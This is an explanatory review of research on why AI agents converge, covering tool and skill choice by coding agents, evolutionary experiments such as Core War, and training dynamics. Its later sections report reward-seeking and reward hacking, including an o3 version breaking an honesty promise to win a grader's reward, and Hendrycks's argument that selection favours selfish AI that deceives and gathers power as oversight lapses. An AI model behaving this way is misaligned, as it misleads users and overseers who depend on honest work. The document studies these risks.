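They conclude that hard constraints change agents' behaviour immediately, while advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. For example, the files had long recommended upvoting good posts, but few comments received any upvotes.

After Moltbook limited new agents, their average activity on the first day fell from 33 actions to four, mostly because they commented less. This looks like the clearest success for hard constraints, but the limits may not explain the whole drop. Moltbook cannot have enforced the new limit of three posts on everyone, because new agents still wrote 3.57 on average. The week after the change also included the many minting accounts that arrived on 9 February. If their owners had set them up only to mint, they would have lowered the average number of comments even without a limit.

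The minting surge also distorts the result for the cryptocurrency ban. The surge happened in the week before the ban, so posts about cryptocurrency would probably have declined anyway. Their share of posts in m/general fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which suggests that the ban had much less effect than the 83% figure implies. By the week after 25 February, their share was 53%.

The ban was also just a sentence in an instruction file, closer to firm advice than to a technical limit. So was a line in the March checklist, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", which Zerhoudi and colleagues credit with halving the number of posts. Agents may follow a specific prohibition more easily than a general request to take part well.

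Other steps in the March checklist had little effect in the first four days. The checklist told agents that their top priority was replying to activity on their own posts, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also told them to upvote everything they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

Agents' use of the default community, m/general, is better evidence that shared instructions made them alike. Every example post in the 41 archived files used m/general, and 63% of all posts went there. About two-thirds of the posts in m/general were minting commands. Without those, it would still have had at least 38% of the remaining posts, based on the paper's figures, although agents had 5,400 communities to choose from. Agents may have copied the example, but new agents also join m/general automatically, which could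 have had the same effect.

Moltbook could separate these causes by experiment. Agents download their instructions from its server, so it could send half of them a file whose examples name a different community. It could also show agents randomly altered vote counts, as researchers did on the news site, and observe what they write next.

Agents can copy each other even without votes or a shared checklist. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to help each other pass a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The wiki's history records what each agent could see before it wrote. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) showed that simple models of copying can reproduce how the agents gathered on certain pages, chose their names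 and kept to each page's style.

On Moltbook, votes help determine which posts agents see. Agents may imitate those posts, so votes could influence what they write even if they ignore their own scores. The evidence so far suggests that such imitation is weak, since comments shared only about 3% of their vocabulary with the posts they answered. But that figure is poor evidence of whether agents copy the format or subject of popular posts when they write their own. To find out, researchers would need a record of which posts the feed showed each agent.

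## Why AI agents come to share tools, skills and scripts

Thousands of Moltbook accounts posted the same line of code because a program had to be able to read it. AI agents that write software also make many of the same choices, usually without seeing each other's work. An agent adding payments to a website may remember a suitable tool from its training or search a public catalogue. It then picks one based on the names and descriptions it sees, uses it, and leaves behind code and settings that later agents will read. At each step, agents may make the same choice because they share a model, a popularity ranking or a set of copied instructions, or because one option is best.

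### Tools remembered from training

Coding agents can choose a tool without looking anything up. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent 2,430 requests such as "add user authentication" to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four small software projects. No request named a tool, and each began from a clean copy of the project. GitHub Actions, a service that tests and publishes code automatically, was the main choice in 152 of the 162 answers that clearly chose a tool for that job. Stripe was the main choice for payments in 64 of 70. The three Claude models tested had the same favourite in 18 of 20 categories when JavaScript and Python projects were counted separately.

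Ong and Vikati acknowledge that Claude Code could favour a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data. Popularity among programmers can't be the only cause, since Claude Code mentioned Redux, a well-known library for managing a web application's data, 23 times but didn't make it the main choice in any of 88 answers. Some of the agreement comes from the task, as Claude Code always chose Vercel to host the JavaScript web projects and usually chose Railway for the Python one. The survey's publisher, Amplifying, sells similar benchmarks to software vendors.

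The three Claude models probably share much of their training data, so a comparison between companies is more informative. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same requests to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The table lists some of the agents' choices and how often each agent made them.

| Choice | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Bun, to run JavaScript | 63% | 13% |
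| Statsig, to switch features on and off | 0% | 27% |
| Cloudflare Workers, to run code close to users | 9% | 49% |
| Grafana, to collect logs | 32% | 43% |
| Custom code, to control users' permissions | 81% | 55% |

The agents had the same favourite in 7 of 12 categories. In six of those seven, the favourite was custom code, which covers anything the agent writes itself. Two agents that both write their own permission system have converged in behaviour, but their programs may have little in common.

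Anthropic owns Bun and OpenAI owns Statsig, so each agent favoured its own company's product. Ong does not conclude that either company arranged this, since documentation and training data could have the same effect. Ownership made no visible difference in a later test of Ruff and uv, two Python tools whose maker OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy. In *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy*, Ong and Vikati (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex chose uv at rates within half a percentage point of each other, and Ruff within four points. The maker's tools made up 75% of all main choices. The two agents use different models, so the remaining explanations for their agreement are similar training data and the quality of the tools.

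Older models also strongly favoured certain libraries and languages. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on 525 Python tasks. All eight used the same three libraries most often. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. When asked to write the initial code for projects where speed and memory safety mattered, the models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, which is designed for such work.

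Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, about as many as the 34 in the benchmark's reference solutions, though Twist and colleagues also take the models' totals as a sign of low diversity. The main prompt told the models to use an external library, but other versions of the prompt gave similar results.

These habits can change from one generation of models to the next. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, custom code made up 11% of choices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Claude Fable 5. Sonnet never wrote its own cache (a temporary store that avoids repeated work), while Fable did so in 57% of answers about caching. In one category, Fable chose the database tool Drizzle 13 times and its older rival Prisma once.

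Fable and Opus 4.8 both answered 248 requests. They agreed on whether to write custom code 95% of the time and on the exact tool 80% of the time. If each had written custom code for a random fifth of the requests, they would still have agreed on whether to write it about 68% of the time. Amplifying attributes the agreement to the models' generation. But some of it must come from the requests, because hardly any competent programmer would build a payment processor from scratch.

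### What skill registries offer

An agent without a suitable tool or procedure in memory can search a *registry*, a public catalogue of tools or skills. Skills registries grew quickly in early 2026. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) reports 2,179 skills on skills.sh on 16 January and 40,285 on 5 February, after 8,857 had appeared on a single day. This growth coincided with a surge of interest in OpenClaw, the program behind Moltbook's agents. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) describes a later copy of the skills.sh catalogue with 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers, fewer than half of which had ten or more downloads a week. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the registry SkillsMP indexed more than four million skill files and ClawHub, OpenClaw's own registry, had more than 85,000 skills.

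Many listings on skills.sh look like copies. Ignoring capitalisation and special characters, Ling and colleagues found that 46.3% of listings had the same name as at least one other. However, two publishers could easily choose an obvious name such as "code review" independently.

Comparing the text of skills suggests less copying than comparing their names. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills from ClawHub and another registry that were in English and had at least 100 downloads. Only 7% of these duplicated another skill's instructions word for word. This count misses copies with even one word changed, and the figures for names and text come from different registries. They still suggest that many skills with the same name contain different instructions.

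An agent's choice of registry could also keep it from coming to share skills with agents that use other registries. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Skill Market*, gathered 11,497 software-engineering skills from four registries and found only 6.3% of them in more than one. They matched skills by the address of the source code, so they would have missed copies published under a new address.

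Registries usually return a ranked list of single skills. Chen and colleagues describe three common methods: matching keywords, comparing the meaning of the query with that of the skill, and ranking by popularity. ClawHub's public search, which matched keywords, returned nothing when they entered a whole request for a sales chart but found relevant skills for single terms such as "excel". When they asked an agent to search ClawHub for the same task, three runs found 11 different skills, several of which did the same job, so identical agents can find different tools.

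Sites also measure popularity differently. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that SkillsMP shows stars, ClawHub shows downloads and skills.sh counts installs. On GitHub, where programmers publish most of this code, users star whole repositories, so every skill in a repository has the same count. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, the 4,061 differently named skills with the most stars on skills.sh came from only 241 repositories. An agent that sorted by stars would often choose skills because their publisher was famous, whether or not the skills were good.

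A registry that lists the most-installed skills first could produce the same cumulative advantage as the ranked list on the music site. Duplicates would weaken this effect by splitting installs among near-identical listings. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how much each extra install raises a skill's rank, or be able to change the order for some visitors.

Installs differ greatly by type of skill. Web-search skills made up 1.4% of listings on skills.sh but averaged 1,268 installs, compared with 235 for skills that generate code. Ling and colleagues suggest that a few reliable search skills serve a very common need. One hugely popular skill can also raise an average.

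No published study appears to have compared install counts with how useful skills are. The nearest evidence is from Cheng and colleagues, who measured a skill's usefulness as the change in an agent's pass rate when it had the skill. They ran 87 tasks with three models in three *harnesses* (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work). On 37% of tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Sometimes the procedure in a skill was too hard for the agent to carry out or adapt.

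For 23 of the tasks, Cheng and colleagues also compared the supplied skill with the five most relevant ones from the registries, all with at least 100 downloads. In 23% of cases, a lower-ranked skill did better than the top-ranked one. When they reordered the skills by whether they covered the operations the task needed, the top-ranked skill passed 4 to 6 percentage points more often. A registry that recommended the same "best" skill to everyone would therefore be wrong for many of its users, even if it ranked skills by average usefulness.

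### Choices from a name and a description

An agent usually sees only a skill's name and a short description at first, and loads the full instructions after choosing it. Agents choose among online services in a similar way. To test whether they favour some services for no good reason, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, put together ten groups of five services that could all answer the same requests, such as questions about the weather. They gave seven language models 100 requests per group and rotated the list so that every service came first once. Their measure of bias is

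bias = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|)

where K is the number of services and P₁ is the share of requests for which the model chose the first one. The result is 0 if the model chooses all of them equally often. With five services, a model that chose one 57% of the time and split the rest evenly would have a bias of 0.37.

The models' average bias towards particular services was between 0.25 and 0.37. They also favoured certain positions in the list, usually the early ones, with an average bias between 0.17 and 0.50. Models depended more on position when no service stood out. Five of the seven models, from five different companies, tended to favour the same services, so switching between them would often have led to the same provider.

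The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the service's description matched the wording of the request. Small changes to a description could shift a model's choices considerably. Blankenstein and colleagues also trained one model further on about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text full of one service's description, which strengthened the model's preference for that provider. None of these factors fully explained the choices. The researchers treated the services as equivalent because all of them could do the job, but some may have been faster or more reliable.

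These results give publishers a reason to rewrite descriptions instead of improving tools. If one publisher's wording wins, rivals can copy it, as authors copied winning pages in the search contests. Popularity rankings could also lead agents with quite different models to choose the same tool, if a registry always lists the most-installed tool first and models favour the first item. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest filtering out unsuitable tools and then choosing at random from the rest. This greatly reduced the bias, but it ignores real differences in quality among the remaining tools.

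An agent can also ignore every skill it has. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, November 2026) describes a plan to measure how often agents load a relevant skill, but has no results yet. The plan is to run 20,400 trials with two models in four harnesses, varying the skills' names and descriptions, the wording of the task and the number of other skills available, up to a total of 140. In the part most relevant to convergence, agents will see four versions of the same skill with different names or descriptions. Most conditions have only ten trials, so comparing two of them will detect only differences of at least 40 percentage points.

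Agents with identical collections of skills may still behave differently, because an agent doesn't always load the skills it needs. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which 64 of 600 skills had descriptions that did not get an agent to load them. They also calculate that if a job needs four skills and an agent has a 60% chance of loading each, independently, it will load all four only 13% of the time.

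### Use, reuse and AGENTS.md

An agent has to use its chosen tool correctly, and some tools are easier for a given model than others. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, asked six models to write code with 170 Python libraries and scored the results. In one example, GPT-4o's code for converting map data scored 90 out of 100 with the GDAL library and 49 with its rival Shapely. Repeated runs of the same request showed a smaller gap, of up to about 20%. Across all models, 11% of pairs of competing libraries had significantly different scores.

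Zhang and colleagues warn of a "Matthew effect", in which libraries that models handle well attract more users and the rest fall out of use. But they also found that the better library in a pair usually depended on the model. Each model's users might therefore settle on their own set of libraries. The whole market would converge only if one model dominated or the models came to have the same strengths.

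Code that an agent writes today may also become training data for later models. Twist and colleagues fear that this will entrench the popular libraries. That is plausible, but new models can still drop old defaults, as Fable does when it chooses Drizzle over Prisma and uses more custom code.

Within a single project, reuse is more direct because the next agent finds the tools that the last one installed. Many projects now also include a file called AGENTS.md, with instructions for any coding agent on how to build and test the software and which conventions to follow. Codex adopted the format in May 2025, and a public specification followed in August.

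Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 32,564 established GitHub projects and found settings for AI coding tools in 2,853, or 9%. Most of these had a general instruction file such as AGENTS.md or Claude Code's equivalent, CLAUDE.md, and 493 used AGENTS.md with no settings for any particular company's tool. Few had skills. All the projects predated 2024, so adoption is probably higher among newer ones.

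Projects can use the same file format with different contents. If a project's AGENTS.md names a particular database, agents that follow the file will use that database there, whichever company made them, but they may use another one in the next project. A preference spreads between projects through the file only when people copy it, so a popular template could have a large effect.

It is also unclear how well agents obey such files. Lulla, Galster and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, have registered nine hypotheses about this but have no results yet. They plan to have Claude Code and Codex build five projects, including a web server and a message broker, in Python and JavaScript. Some agents will have no instruction file, some will have one with an instruction to prefer existing libraries, and others will have one with an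 instruction to prefer custom code. The main hypothesis is that both instructions will change how often agents use a library. Another is that an instruction file will have a stronger effect than a skill with the same text. The researchers will also check whether agents tell the user about every library they add.

### Twenty runs of the same research project

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated runs of an agent on one task, with the same model and instructions, produce the same results. In earlier research, 73 human teams had used the same survey data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and had reached widely different estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the data to Claude Code and Codex and ran each agent 20 times, with the same prompt and no memory of earlier runs. They then compared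 the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

Each run or team produced several statistical analyses. The researchers checked each analysis for 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include. They measured the similarity of two analyses by dividing the number of choices that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one.

| Group | Analyses per run or team | Typical similarity within the group | Largest set of identical analyses |
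|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 16 | About 0.45 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 53 | About 0.45 | 18 |
| Codex | 18 | 0.70 | 17 |

Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as those of the human teams, even though they all came from one model and one prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex also matched human diversity, but it did so only in the number of analyses, which were much more alike. Both agents included Eastern European countries in only 5% to 10% of runs, compared with 25% of human teams. An agent can therefore try many statistical methods and still narrow the question in the same way nearly every time.

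The agents' estimates were mostly close to the humans', and most analyses found no clear effect. The researchers then changed the prompt. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduced support made little difference to their estimates or conclusions. A more direct instruction, to choose the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, raised the number of Claude Code runs that supported it from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, although the estimates hardly changed. With Codex the number rose only from 3 to 5.

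One shared sentence in the prompt thus made Claude Code's conclusions almost uniform, although its methods remained diverse. If many researchers used the same prompt template with a slant like this, a count of their conclusions would show overwhelming support for the hypothesis, and comparing only their estimates would not reveal the problem.

### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on the same model or algorithm, their choices and errors become correlated. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this *algorithmic monoculture*. In a 2021 paper, they showed that hiring can be worse overall when every employer uses the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one employer.

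A group of analysts can have a similar problem. Suppose five analysts vote on whether a hypothesis is true. If they work independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all switch to the same AI model, which is right 80% of the time, each analyst becomes more accurate. But all five now give the same answer, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

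Users who share a tool risk failing at the same time. For example, a town has two pharmacies that each need a software library for prescriptions. Library A fails on 1 day in 100 and library B on 2 days in 100, and a failure affects every user at once. Each pharmacy is better off with A. If both choose it, the town has no working pharmacy on 1 day in 100. If one chooses B instead, and the libraries fail independently, the town has no working pharmacy on only 1 day in 5,000.

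However, with two libraries the town loses an average of 3 pharmacy-days in every 100 days, compared with 2 if both pharmacies use A. Using two libraries is better only if losing both pharmacies at once is more than about three times as bad as losing one. For a library that draws charts, two failures on the same day are probably no worse than two failures on different days, so everyone should use the better library.

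The example also assumes that A and B have nothing in common. Two libraries may depend on the same component, and models from different companies may have learned from the same web pages. A company that uses two models as a safeguard should check that they make different mistakes, especially since most of the models in *BiasBusters* had similar preferences.

Standards have large benefits. A widely used library has many users to find its faults, and programmers can move between projects without learning a new tool. Twist and colleagues note that familiar libraries also make it quicker to build a first version and easier to connect programs. Some standards even protect variety. All four harnesses in *Skill Roulette* read the same skill format, so users can switch harnesses without rewriting their skills. If everyone used the same product, a fault in it could affect them all, but a common format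 lets people replace a faulty product.

If one model wrote a thousand caches separately, they could all contain the same mistake, but a list of the libraries that the programs use would not reveal this monoculture. The maintainers of a published library can fix a flaw once and send every user the update, whereas the owner of each program with custom code would have to find and fix the flaw separately.

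## Convergence in populations selected for success

Programs that share no code can come to behave alike if they all have to succeed at the same task. This is hard to study in registries or on social networks, because nobody can rerun their history. In a computer experiment, researchers can evolve a population of programs, choose the rule for survival and repeat the process from many starting points.

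One of the first systems of this kind was Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. Its programs shared one memory, copied themselves and competed for processor time. Ray gave them no task, but some evolved into parasites that used other programs' code to reproduce. A later system, Avida, gave each program its own memory and rewarded programs that carried out logical operations. Its programs evolved to perform complex ones. Developers of game-playing AI use a related method, *self-play*, in which a system trains against itself or its earlier versions. Self-play has produced strong players of backgammon, Go and StarCraft II.

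A winning strategy may later lose because its opponents keep improving. Biologists call this a *Red Queen* dynamic, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) created this dynamic by having a language model write the competing programs.

### Programs that fight for memory

The programs play Core War, a game from 1984 in which players write short programs called warriors. The warriors take turns running in one simulated memory, a ring of 8,000 cells that each hold an instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. Some instructions stop any program that runs them, so many warriors scatter these around the memory. Others copy themselves to several places, or search for their opponent before they attack.

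Each run of the main experiment began with one warrior written by a person. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini then wrote and edited new warriors, and the one that did best against the starting warrior became the first champion. In the next round, candidates fought the starting warrior and the first champion at once, and in the full version each new champion faced all the earlier ones. The model received a manual for the game and a request to improve the program, but no battle results, so any improvement across rounds came from selection.

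A battle with N warriors lasts T steps, and a warrior's fitness is

fitness = sum of (N/T) × (1/number of warriors alive), over every step the warrior survives

Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and one dies after 20,000. Until then they share the reward equally and get 0.25 each. The survivor collects the whole reward for the remaining 60,000 steps, which adds 1.5 and brings its total to 1.75. If both had survived, each would have scored 1. A warrior can therefore raise its fitness by living longer or by killing its opponent sooner.

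Kumar and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a *quality-diversity* search, which keeps good programs of many different kinds. A simpler search that repeatedly edits only the best warrior often gets stuck in Core War, where a small edit can ruin a program. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use. At each step it picks a program from the grid at random, has the model edit it, and tests the result. The new program takes the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a weaker program.

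A warrior with a fitness of 0.9 can therefore survive alongside one that scores 1.6 if they occupy different cells, and a later edit may turn the weaker one into the best of all. When the researchers put every candidate in a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

### Similar results from different code

Selection against a single opponent produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved warriors defeated or tied with 96% of these opponents, but each one defeated or tied with only 28% on average.

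The main experiment ran for many rounds from 96 starting warriors. The researchers tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. They measured each champion's behaviour by its list of 317 fitness scores, and its implementation by a text embedding, a numerical summary of its source code. Over the rounds, the champions defeated or tied with more opponents, and the score lists from separate runs became more alike, while the code stayed about as varied.

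The convergence was weak. It appeared in averages over many runs but not in every run, and if the fitted trend held, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Change within each run also slowed, but this was partly inevitable, since adding an eleventh opponent makes less difference than adding a second.

A warrior's scores measure its success but not its strategy. Two warriors that quickly beat all 317 opponents would have nearly the same list of scores, even if one won by copying itself and the other by planting fatal instructions. Some of the convergence may therefore only reflect the champions' improvement. Kumar and colleagues' pictures of evolved warriors fighting each other still show a variety of strategies. Comparing champions that defeated the same number of opponents would show whether they had also come to win and lose against the same ones.

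The measure of code is also imperfect because an embedding can reflect names and comments that do not affect what a program does. Still, a simple statistical model that used only the embeddings predicted 46% of the variation in how many opponents a warrior could handle.

Selection is a more likely cause of the convergence than the language model that all the runs shared. A shared model may have made the AI authors in the search contests converge, but here its editing habits should have made the code more alike, which didn't happen. Running the same process with champions chosen at random could test this explanation.

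In Core War, programs in separate runs could not copy each other, and selection depended only on what a program did, so many kinds of code could succeed. In the search contests, authors could read the winning page and borrow its wording. A common task is enough to explain why agents with unrelated code perform equally well. But if agents share arbitrary details, such as the same odd variable name, they have probably copied each other or learned from the same source.

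When candidates have to beat only the latest champion, the population can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, with B beating A, C beating B and A beating C. The number of these three-way cycles fell by 77% when candidates faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest one. Creators on a platform usually compete only with current posts, so an old format may do well again once its rivals have disappeared.

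### Inherited advice in a cooperation game

Core War warriors gain only at each other's expense, but in many other settings agents can all do better by cooperating. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether selection would lead agents to cooperate. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all models from that year. These are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of interest for how the same selection rule affected different models.

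In each generation, 12 agents started with 10 units of a resource each and played 12 rounds, each time with a new partner. In each round, one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, who received double that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles. The average agent would have finished with 30,720 units if everyone had always given everything, and with 10 if nobody had given anything.

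The richest six agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and used them to write their own strategies. This was repeated for ten generations, with five runs per model.

An agent that gives less keeps more, so letting the richest agents survive should favour stinginess unless other agents give less to stingy partners. The agents could do this because they knew how much a partner had given in its last turn as a donor. They also knew how generous the recipient in that turn had been beforehand, so they could tell an agent that was simply stingy from one that had refused to help a stingy partner.

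Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version in which agents could spend resources to destroy twice that amount of a partner's. The last column of the table comes from this version. The opening donations come from sample strategies, and the change per generation comes from each model's best run.

| Model | Opening donation, generation 1 | Opening donation, generation 10 | Change in average donation per generation | Encounters with punishment |
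|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 62% | +4.35% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "moderate" | "moderate" | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 6% | −1.65% | 1.65% |

On average, only the Claude populations became richer over the generations. The option to punish made them even richer, but Gemini agents punished so often that they became much poorer.

The populations diverged partly because the agents began with different strategies and responded differently to ungenerous partners. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. The models also seemed to revise inherited advice in opposite directions. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

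This last difference can make two populations diverge even if selection is the same in both. Suppose the six survivors in each population give 42% on average. If the new agents in one population decide to give 47% after reading the survivors' advice, the next generation's average is 44.5%. If the new agents in the other decide to give 36%, the average is 39%. In the Price equation described earlier, the two populations have the same selection term but different transmission terms. Vallinder and Hughes regard their evidence for this bias as anecdotal. To confirm it, they would compare new agents' strategies while keeping the rest of the population fixed.

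Populations of the same model also diverged. Cooperation grew in the three Claude runs where agents gave at least 50% on average in the first generation, and failed in the two where they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of generosity at the start. But even if the starting level made no difference, the two least generous runs would be the two that failed one time in ten by chance.

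The survival rule compared agents only with others in their own population. A rich, cooperative population therefore had no advantage over a poor one, and half its agents still dropped out. If customers could choose between whole populations, the cooperative ones might spread. Each population used a single model, so the experiment did not test whether GPT-4o agents could exploit generous Claude agents.

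Agents can also converge without selection. Vallinder and Hughes cite an experiment in which language models changed stories as they passed them to each other. The stories became more alike when the network had more connections, though no metric rewarded one story over another.

### Selection inside training

Training applies selection within a single model. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a training loop that runs many instances of a model, carries those that earn a reward into the next round and drops the rest. The replicator equation also describes one learner's trial and error, so a model can converge on a few strategies by itself. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses this *strategy collapse*, in which solutions with an above-average advantage become more probable and the model tends to stop using the others.

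A reward depends on what a model produces, so two models can earn the same reward for different reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

Reward-seeking differs from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of an AI-controlled boat that hacked its reward by spinning in circles but had no concept of a grader. A model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it could rig its tests but solves the task properly because it expects the grader to notice the rigging.

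Højmark and colleagues compared the influence of the grader with that of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the documents had covered only the grader's preference, the model might have assumed that everyone else shared it.

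The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

where R₁ is how often the model used double quotation marks when it had learned that the grader preferred them, and R₂ is how often it did so when it had learned the opposite. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. To check the method, they trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

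They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The last column of the table gives the formula's results for the published rates.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
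|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It mostly stopped lying after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over other parties also tended to grow during training, though by varying amounts.

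These measurements cover mainly coding tasks and a single training run of one model. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that the documents about the grader had more influence because they differed from the others in some other way. Such a difference is a harder way to explain the trend, because the early and late versions were given the same kinds of documents, unless the later versions learned more from them.

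*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) replicated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Olmo may have had too little training for reward-seeking to develop, or its training tasks may have differed in some important way. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but the Olmo result suggests that training does not always have this effect.

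### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Højmark and colleagues measured how reward-seeking changed during training, but not what caused the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

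A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model trains for 200 rounds, divided equally among several kinds of task. For each kind, it can use a trick that works only on that kind, or a general method that works on all of them, which is to work out what the grader rewards. At first it uses the trick 1,000 times as often as the general method. Each round increases the weights of the general method and that task's trick by 5%. The general method's weight therefore grows in all 200 rounds, while each trick's weight grows only in rounds with its kind of task.

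| Kinds of task | Rounds in which each trick grows | Final share of the general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 12% |
| 4 | 50 | 60% |
| 10 | 20 | 87% |

The mathematical model in *Physics of RL* shows the same pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is needed for it to dominate, and this relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

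However, the same calculation applies to any method that works on many kinds of task, including trying to do what the user meant. Varied training could strengthen that method just as much. Training would favour reward-seeking instead if graders often rewarded something other than what users wanted, or if reward-seeking was more common at the start. The research group Geodesic uses a simplified model to study how an AI's starting point affects its training, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which early advantages grow.

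Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour equally, and states that it is far from certain any of them will arise. It also mentions *inoculation prompting*, a training technique that can help good motivations compete. OpenAI rewarded a model for honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations, and found evidence that these traits can carry over to other situations.

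Researchers could test the prediction about variety by training copies of one model with equal computing budgets, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then measuring reward-seeking in each. They would need to keep the quality of the graders the same, because a varied set of tasks could also contain more graders that are easy to fool.

### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

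Hendrycks applies the logic of selection to the whole population of AI systems. He argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they will pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection, and that competition will make selection a dominant force in AI development. In the paper's hypothetical story, companies give AI agents more and more decisions because agents are cheaper and faster than people. If an agent works for a year without needing correction, its company stops checking it to save money. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind, and others copy the most successful designs. The traits of AI agents then depend less on what their designers wanted than on which agents spread. This could happen quickly, because many generations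 of AI could pass in minutes.

Hendrycks also argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally do better. Deceiving people and gaining power can also help an agent reach its goals. He accepts that evolution can produce cooperation, as it has in ants, but argues that AI development is different and that the mechanisms behind human altruism may fail with AI. If he is right, it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic agents, because other developers' less altruistic agents would outcompete them.

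The argument about options does not show that selfish agents will win. An agent that breaks the law to increase its company's profits harms other people but may be perfectly loyal to the company. Competition between companies could select for this kind of loyalty without giving agents any interests of their own. Extra options can also be a disadvantage if customers avoid agents that might use them. For example, a bank might pay more for an agent it could trust never to break the law.

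One objection is that variation in AI models is not blind like biological mutation, because developers decide what to train a model on and can discard a bad version before anyone uses it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* notes that a reward can act only on the behaviour and motivations a model tries during training, so developers could influence the outcome by shaping what it tries. Hendrycks replies that competition will weaken this control. The o3 results partly support him, since reward-seeking grew although nobody set out to teach it. But that run left out safety training, one of the ways developers exercise control.

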